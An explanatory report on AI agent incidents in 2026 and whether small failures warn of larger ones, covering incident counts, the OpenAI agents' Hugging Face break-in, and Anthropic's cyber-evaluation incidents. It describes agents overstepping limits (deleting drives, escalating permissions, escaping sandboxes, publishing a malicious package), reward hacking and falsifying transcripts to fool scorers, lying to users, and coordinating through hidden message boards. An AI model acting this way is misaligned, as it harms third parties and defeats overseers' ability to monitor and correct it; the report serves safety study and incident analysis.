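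In two recorded incidents, AI coding agents deleted users' data. Claude Code ran the command "terraform destroy" and deleted a service's entire infrastructure, including a database with two and a half years of students' submissions. Antigravity, Google's coding tool, was asked to clear the cache and ran a delete command on the whole D: drive instead of one project folder, without asking for confirmation. The drive held years of photographs and client work.

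A third agent, built with the program OpenClaw, had access to a user's email. It deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop, and later acknowledged that it had violated the instructions.

In each of these cases the agent had enough access to do damage but not to cause a catastrophe, and the damage was easy to see. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harm in their collection was limited, minor or easy to reverse. They attribute this to where agents work, because people can often restore code and data from backups. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its public API, the service through which other companies use its models. Mistakes in other fields may be harder to undo.

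### What the counts show

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London has produced the most useful series of incident counts over time. Shaffer Shane and colleagues there collected about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI and a problem or strong reaction and that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. One language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 5. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents for the period from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026.

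The researchers call these incidents "scheming-related", a broad term that includes any misaligned or covert behavior, even if the system has no plan to gain power later. About three quarters of the incidents scored 5, the minimum, which means the behavior was minor, the evidence was partial or there was some doubt about credibility. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the top-scoring case, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice.

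Incidents grew much faster than online discussion of AI problems:

| Measure | October 12 to November 12, 2025 | February 9 to March 12, 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Distinct incidents that scored 5 or more | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

The comparison makes it unlikely that the increase came entirely from people complaining more about AI. The researchers accept that the increase could reflect a change in the models' behavior, wider use of agents, or more attention to good evidence.

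The centre now runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, or about 5 a day in June and 10 a day in July. July's daily rate was the same as in February and March, although headlines such as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) called the month a record. If the observatory still counts in the same way, incidents rose steeply over the winter, were lower in June and rose again in July.

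### The missing denominator

The number of recorded incidents is the product of four quantities:

incidents recorded = hours of agent use × failures per hour × share noticed × share reported

The public incident counts do not separate growth in the use of agents from agents behaving worse for a given amount of use. Use certainly grew. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. In a later study, Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025.

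If agent use doubled while Shaffer Shane and colleagues were collecting posts, and people became 1.7 times as likely to post about a failure, the count would rise 3.4-fold with no change in failures per hour of use. A 4.9-fold rise would then require failures per hour of use to increase by about 44%. If use tripled instead, no increase would be needed.

Longer tasks also make each run riskier, even if the agent is no worse. If an agent has a 0.01% chance of a serious failure in each minute it works alone, it will fail in about 0.25% of 25-minute runs and 0.45% of 45-minute runs. This effect of autonomy still matters to the argument about warning shots, because longer runs produce more small failures for people to notice, but it isn't evidence that the agent's goals have changed.

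The share of incidents that people notice and report can also change. The observatory counts an incident only if a user notices it, considers it important and posts about it on X. Most of those users are software developers, as Eastern Eye (2026) reported, and the observatory thinks its figures are probably too low. This undercount would distort the trend only if the share of missed incidents changed over time. For example, a viral story about a deleted database might lead developers to post about losses they would previously have kept to themselves.

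Selection affects METR's catalogue even more. METR chose the 18 incidents from its own tests as the most interesting after quickly reviewing more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Almost half the catalogue comes from Anthropic's system cards, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more about its models' misbehavior than other companies do. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios story saying that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior, far more than the catalogue contains.

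The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Testing whether failures grow with autonomy would also require counting failures per hour of agent work at each level of access, with the same monitoring throughout. The incident counts lack a denominator like Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions. Anthropic estimated how risky those actions were and that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but it did not estimate how many went against the user's wishes.

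### Erratic behavior and consistent wrong goals

Even a good measure of failures per hour would not show what caused them. An agent may consistently pursue something its user doesn't want, or it may simply behave erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two separately. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

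error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behavior is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its attempts differ from one another. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

On coding tasks, for example, they looked at which automatic checks the model's code passed. Each check scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the model fails a check in all 30 attempts, its average is 0, so the squared bias is 1, the variance is 0 and the incoherence is 0. The coin agent is like this, since it runs to the end of the level every time. If the model passes in 27 attempts and fails in three, its average is 0.9. The squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the incoherence is 0.09/(0.01 + 0.09), or 90%.

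Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, coding and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. When the researchers divided attempts at the same task into a shorter and a longer half, the longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although about equally successful, so the fact that harder tasks take longer does not fully explain the pattern.

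Larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. Averaging answers from several attempts reduced the variance, but averaging cannot undo an irreversible action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a drive.

The researchers expect future AI systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. Small failures would then keep providing warning shots as agents worked alone for longer, since erratic systems do not wait for a better opportunity. But engineers could learn less from each failure, because an accident with no stable cause gives little indication of what will go wrong next.

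The evidence for this forecast has limits. The models date from 2025 and are much weaker than those of late 2026. The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believed the training objectives matched what people wanted. They worry that bias would dominate where the training objective is wrong, as it was for OpenAI's boat.

The measure can also classify rare but purposeful failures as incoherent. If the repair agent deletes a troublesome test in three attempts out of 30 and fixes the fault in the rest, its incoherence is 90%, even if each deletion is a competent way to reach the same goal of clearing the warning.

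A single incident report cannot settle which explanation is right, because nobody has run the same situation 30 times, but its details can make one explanation more likely. Antigravity seems to have misread an instruction and picked the wrong folder, and deleting the whole drive served no apparent goal. Two cases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected look different. A Gemini agent edited a configuration file to change its own permission from reading files to writing them. OpenAI's Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then escalated its permissions and wrote a file anyway.

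Both agents competently bypassed a restriction, which fits a proxy goal such as "finish the task". The researchers found many coding assistants that tried to deploy code even though users had explicitly prohibited it, and suggest that training may have given such systems an implicit goal of coding. This pattern is good evidence that many agents value finishing a task more than their users would like, but weaker evidence of goal misgeneralization, because training that rewarded finished work and failed to penalize broken rules would produce the same behavior.

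### How many of the failures were non-deceptive?

None of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue is known to be a treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well at first to hide its goal. In 25 of them, the agent deceived someone about what it was doing, for example by hiding that it had cheated on a task, but there is no evidence that it had been hiding a goal all along. All 44 therefore provisionally count as non-deceptive in this sense, but there is no exact count because nobody has classified the incidents this way.

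The posts on X are weaker evidence on this point. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no case in which a model pretended to share its trainers' values or deliberately underperformed on a test. But they note that these behaviors occur in training and testing, and a screenshot of one conversation is unlikely to reveal a pretense kept up for months.

Even short-lived lies can keep a small failure from serving as a warning. One coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, then invented data to make the repair look successful. It said it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 said it had saved a user's files to disk when it had only kept them in its working memory. The user asked twice whether the files were safe, and both times the model said they were. The data was then lost when the system condensed the model's memory to make room.

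## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the signs that preceded it

Understanding how one failure leads to the next requires studying individual incidents, not just counting them. The best documented is the break-in of July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI described the events in a technical report in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how the agents had behaved and reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

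### Small failures from May to early July

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes. It intended most of them to have no contact with one another, and it cut many off from the internet. They still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them a shared login to Artifactory, an internal service that stores software packages and fetches new ones from outside. The agents repeatedly used this service to get around their restrictions. The table follows OpenAI's chronology.

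| Date (2026) | What agents did | Access they used | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Left notes for one another in Artifactory | The shared login | An internal OpenAI team, in late May |
| May 26 | Reached the internet | Artifactory's own connection to it | The same team, at about that time |
| June 26 to July 4 | Took administrator control of Artifactory | The shared login and an unknown flaw | Responders, on July 5 |
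| July 8 | Started a new message board and reached the internet again | Folders in the rebuilt Artifactory, and further flaws | OpenAI, after an alert on July 19 |
| July 10–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Passwords and keys that users had exposed online, then flaws in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, by July 13; OpenAI, on July 20 |
| July 19 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Control of Artifactory and a known flaw in the operating system | OpenAI's monitoring tool, the same day |

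An agent in training left the first note in Artifactory because it needed a protein database file that it could not reach. The note, which was harmless, asked other agents to upload the file if they found it. The shared login let the agent write files, so it did not have to break into anything. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, and the notes became a message board.

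On May 26, agents made Artifactory send requests to the internet for them, partly using tips from the board. The same day, agents in an unrelated training run found six Hugging Face users' access keys exposed online and used them to create a repository on the platform, where they set up a relay for reaching other sites. OpenAI's agents were therefore using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, though OpenAI has found no evidence that the earlier incident led to the attack.

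In late June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a program. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and they kept it for more than a week.

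They lost it because they overloaded the service, which failed on July 4. Responders found unauthorized administrator accounts, took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it without the flaw, which also erased the message board. OpenAI then believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or grasp its importance, even though an internal team and the on-call responders had seen it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

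### The new message board and the attack

The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for several days. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off for the test.

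In each ExploitGym task, an agent must use one specified flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got into the target program. Late on July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its assigned flaw could not lead to the flag. It had noticed that other agents were using the same Artifactory service, so it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way and had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the target.

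The agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag they had already calculated, because OpenAI's automatic scorer checked only the flag. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check transcripts of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive this transcript check, which OpenAI had not installed.

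Hundreds of agents worked on this together. Some tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, and others tried to find out how the scorer worked or to alter their transcripts. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find clues about the scorer in records of earlier test runs.

On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face server disclose unrelated files. After another agent reproduced the attack, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and took production credentials, some internal data and four private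 code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents had used the main board by July 13, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack began, more than 90% joined.

A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at about the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. No decision by the agents or by OpenAI's security staff is known to have ended the break-in.

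### July 19

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI found out about its agents' role because the agents had gone on to attack OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the machines running Artifactory, and they later gained administrator control of its cluster. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

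In a separate run that day, agents powered by a different internal model found a key that earlier agents had stolen and left in Artifactory's storage. They used it to make themselves administrators without needing to discover the original flaw.

OpenAI treats the attacks on its own infrastructure as separate from the events behind the Hugging Face break-in, but the attacks did lead investigators to Hugging Face. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in.

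### Tasks that could not be solved as intended

Bad luck does not explain PHASEONE10841's case. ExploitGym's developers estimate that, contrary to their intent, 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the July message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved, since (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

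The earlier failures also began when agents lacked something they needed for a task. The agent that left the first note in May was missing a file. A few days earlier, another agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on links it could not open, so it tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. OpenAI had not meant to make that task impossible either. It also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, so more autonomy gave a blocked agent more time to find a forbidden route.

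Training had rewarded this kind of persistence. In one task, an agent had to edit a social media post to show a particular update time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time directly and received a positive reward. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the internal model. This is reward hacking, and much of the July behavior looks like a continuation of it, aimed at the scorer.

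The message board may be closer to goal misgeneralization. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes they generalized from this to collaborating through unapproved channels.

The break-in took place during a hacking test with safeguards off and a large share of broken tasks, and this setting may partly explain the models' behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. But missing files and dead links are also common in office work. A lower rate per agent is also less reassuring when agents can communicate, because a single agent found the credentials that hundreds went on to use.

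### Deceiving the scorer

The break-in does not appear to have been a treacherous turn. Agents had been misbehaving since May, so there was no long period of good behavior that could have hidden a plan. They also stated in their reasoning what they were doing, in clipped but ordinary language. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

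Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as seeking a solution to their task or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents, with some agents in more than one category. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60% and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%, though the investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test.

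The agents still used deceptive methods, including a way to make it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or more than 7%, contain outputs falsified in this way. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious trials like this one, and the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer.

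OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That claim is hard to reconcile with the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors use a different record. This matters for oversight because a falsified transcript would mislead a person who relied on it, whether or not the agent altered it with human readers in mind.

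Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies. They seldom reasoned about deceiving humans, and the clearest examples were mild compared with the attack itself. For example, one agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as a temporary diagnostic. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them did so.

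Some agents refused to take part. One saw others running commands on Hugging Face's servers and reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Such scruples rarely changed what agents did. One more typical agent recognized that the attack was out of scope but then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

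Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. Of all the agents' behavior, this self-sacrifice is the hardest to explain with a simple proxy goal such as "pass my test". Many of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a calculated flag, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Even so, they gave up their remaining chances for a benefit that only later agents could enjoy. This conflicts with the argument that a system will misbehave early if its goal ends with its current task, because that argument assumes each agent looks after its own task.

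Nothing suggests that the agents had hidden a goal until they were strong enough to act on it, so the case is non-deceptive in the sense that matters most for warning shots. But the agents were willing to falsify records, and there was no guarantee that the falsifications would stay crude.

### Limits of the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their seven agreed questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI had responded. The formal period ran from June 26 to July 13, but almost all their data dates from July 7 onward. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the notes in May, the decision not to stop the run on June 27, and the events of July 19.

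The investigators could not run the internal model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. As a result, nobody outside the company could test, for example, whether the same agents would have behaved well if every task had been solvable.

The investigators also had too much material to read, with tens of thousands of messages and many transcripts that ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One failed to make clear that the disguised change to the Hugging Face repository was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were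 not confident that they would have caught them.

This casts more doubt on the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans than on the basic chronology. The number of messages and the order of events can be checked against the records, but the finding about deception depends on a model's judgments of intent, which may have been too lenient.

The roughly 285 transcripts available to the investigators on their second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, which the investigators estimate captured slightly over 90% of what agents did on the board from July 7 to 13. They discovered the falsified outputs only after receiving this set; an earlier search for deception had missed them.

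OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing credits but did not otherwise pay for the work. It could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their main findings.

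### Whether the early steps gave usable warning

OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the accompanying post, published the same day, that they "should have". The evidence favors "should have". Employees saw both the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, and responders saw the board again on June 27, two weeks before it. At both points, OpenAI could have stopped the runs before any agent attacked Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

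This escalation gave usable warning, but OpenAI did not use it. Small failures came first, as the argument for early failures predicts, and some people noticed them in time. But those people either did not recognize a blocked agent's note as the start of something dangerous or did not convey the danger to the leaders who later rebuilt Artifactory.

OpenAI discovered the rise in probing during training only afterwards, when it reviewed old records. It had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to detect these specific behaviors after studying the incident.

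The time available for a response also shrank as the agents gained access. Agents first successfully used Artifactory to reach the internet two weeks after the first note, and they took administrator control a month after that. OpenAI discovered this nine days later. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

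## How a jump in capability or access could skip the small failures

OpenAI's agents took two months to get from a harmless note to an attack on another company, and people saw some of the steps in between. If a system's capability or access jumped far enough to skip the levels at which failures would be small (a discontinuity), there might be no steps to see. At least five kinds of change could have this effect, some of which require a system that deceives people.

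| What changes | How small failures could be skipped | Does it require deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Systems go quickly from too weak to alarm anyone to too strong to stop | Only if systems in between wait for a better chance |
| Options | A drastic option becomes feasible for a system that never considered it before | No |
| Access | A system gains many new powers at once | No |
| Numbers | Many systems fail together | Yes for a planned revolt, no for a shared fault or imitation |
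| Speed | The next system arrives before people understand the last failure | No |

### The range between harmless and unstoppable

Kokotajlo doubted that early failures would happen because he thought they required an AI in a very narrow range of capability, strong enough to do frightening damage but weak enough to fail at taking over the world. As an example, he imagined an AI about as capable as a very smart politician that escapes and takes over North Korea before people stop it. He thought such events unlikely, partly because an AI would probably realize it was in this range and wait until it was stronger. He gave about a 5% chance to an exception, in which an AI gains little by waiting and so gambles on poor odds.

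According to one reply, the range may be narrow for humans if only conquering a country counts, but many people could kill others or terrify a nation without being unstoppable. The same reply predicted that AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten their users and AI soldiers would desert, with occasional spectacular cases.

The incidents of 2026 support the reply. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were able to compromise the company's servers, but the company could still lock them out. However, the reply also conceded that developers might gradually eliminate every other kind of failure until only patient, treacherous systems remained. In that case, the earlier failures would help only if people had generalized from them.

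In Kokotajlo's argument the AI waits, which requires deception because it has to behave well in the meantime. A system that hides nothing could skip the range only if it crossed it very fast, or if its behavior changed abruptly while its capability grew smoothly.

Abrupt changes of this kind have occurred in experiments. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on slightly wrong rewards and varied their capability, for example by using larger networks or longer training. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at what the designers actually wanted. In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car merging onto a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, but those with larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp so that highway traffic stayed fast. The researchers called such abrupt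 shifts phase transitions and warned that they make AI systems harder to monitor.

Newer studies of language models have had mixed results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that training a model to reason raised its rate of reward hacking by between 32% and 170%. *SpecBench* (2026) measured reward hacking in coding agents as the gap between their results on tests they could see and their results on hidden tests of the same specification. This gap was smaller for stronger models, though it never disappeared. Neither study settles whether thresholds exist. The first, for example, compared models only before and after reasoning training, so it can't show whether the rate rose gradually.

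There is some evidence that mild reward hacking can be an early sign of worse behavior. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment that trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) summarizes an Anthropic study in which a model that learned to cheat in coding training also showed sabotage-like behavior in some evaluations. However, the training in the first experiment was artificial, and the models rewrote their rewards less than 1% of the time in new settings, so a small test could easily have missed this.

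### Options a system has not considered

An honest system may pass over a drastic option for years because the option would not work or because the system has not thought of it. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy behaves helpfully until it is intelligent enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Good behavior before that point is weak evidence of what a system will do afterward.

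A slight increase in skill could make an AI switch abruptly from honest work to tampering, even if its goal stays the same. Suppose the goal is to raise a company's customer ratings. Honest work reliably adds 10 points. Tampering with the ratings database adds 40 points if it succeeds, which happens with probability p, and nothing if it fails. The expected gain from tampering is 40p, so the AI works honestly as long as p is below 25%. If a new version raises p from 24% to 26%, the AI goes from never tampering to always tampering.

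This AI is not a schemer, because it compares only what it can gain now.

The best reply is that real systems don't estimate their chances so precisely. Suppose the true chance of success is 15%, but the AI's estimates vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In about 2% of runs, it will overestimate its chances enough to try, and 85% of those attempts will fail. A company that runs the system thousands of times will see dozens of failed attempts before tampering becomes worthwhile. The reply is weaker for options that no version of the system would think of until shortly before they became feasible, and for options it would attempt only once.

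*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* questions a different step, the assumption that nobody can predict what an AI will do with new options. The essay argues that an AI's habit of following instructions may carry over even to options it never had in training, such as replacing people with puppets that praise it. Models that learned to follow instructions in one narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in programming and in other languages. The essay also argues that evolution's training carried over better than the common comparison with birth control suggests. Birth control lets people defeat the "purpose" for which evolution shaped them, but most people still want children.

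This gives some reason to expect good behavior in new situations, but the essay claims only that it is plausible. A system that had learned a slightly wrong version of "follow instructions" would pass the same tests.

### Anthropic's four accidental jumps in access

A developer that expands a system's access on purpose can add one permission at a time. Access can also grow by accident, as it did in four incidents at Anthropic. The company described three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), then added a fourth and a much longer analysis in September.

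All four occurred in hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. As in ExploitGym, the model had to retrieve a flag from a target machine. The instructions told the Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models. Each run involved one agent and lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

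The first incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognized that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but the abort command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times. The model eventually found a way onto the internet and into a machine belonging to an outside organization, where it used a password from a file to become an administrator. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when its token budget ran out.

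Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it widened its search and found a real company with almost the same name. The model noted that the website and its users were real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user account. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in three other runs.

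An internal research model, about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, lost access to its target machine when the test environment automatically shut it down. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and concluded that it was in a complete replica. It assumed neighboring systems were targets meant for other contestants, broke into one and installed a script to control it remotely. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name.

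Mythos 5 caused the incident that concerns Anthropic most. It read in the exercise's documents that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. The model set out to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to register, and most email services required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It finally found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

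Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after publication. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic later added signs that the internet was real and re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from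 publishing the package by the original route.

None of the four incidents appears to be a treacherous turn. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. But it also found that Mythos 5 may not have been entirely candid about its beliefs. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise.

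### Whether the accidents skipped the small failures

Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It had already reported milder versions of the same behavior, in which Claude Fable 5 rationalized price-fixing in a simulated business and Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials. This supports Shah's view that milder failures come before dangerous ones.

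Yet Anthropic's tests before release did not show how severe the problem was. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. After the incidents, Anthropic simulated such situations. The second column below gives the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, during a hacking exercise. The third gives the share in which the model tried to leave its sandbox during other technical work.

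| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An engineer who had measured only the three older models would not have predicted 82% for Mythos 5. Greater capability doesn't seem to explain this, because the more capable Mythos 5.1 did much better. Anthropic believes a training decision contributed. It had developed exercises that rewarded models for accepting failure when a task was impossible, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. The exact percentages should be treated with caution, because an automated tester was trying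 to provoke bad behavior and the models correctly thought they were in a simulation.

Training in simulations may have made the jump more dangerous. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest on a mock website or application and justified it by saying that nothing was real, which was true. Anthropic suggests that models with such training may lean towards believing that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. The habit, harmless in training, became harmful as soon as the connection was real.

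The four failures were still survivable, and Anthropic calls them "valuable warning shots". The models mostly used basic techniques, and the damage reached a handful of organizations. A jump in access therefore skips the small failures only if the system can already do great harm with what it gains. The same open connection would be much more dangerous with a model several generations more capable.

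The best reply to worries about jumps in access is that developers can divide a large change into many small ones. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that developers start with AI agents they can trust with research projects that would take a human expert a year. These agents would build successors that could be trusted with two-year projects, and so on. Each generation would have to oversee only a slightly more capable one, so no AI would suddenly have to behave well in circumstances unlike its training. A critic of the essay objected that nobody knows how to grade alignment research well enough to notice an AI evading oversight.

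The plan also assumes that developers know what access their systems have, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. Access can cause problems even when it is deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute intentionally gave Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there.

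### Models that the public never sees fail

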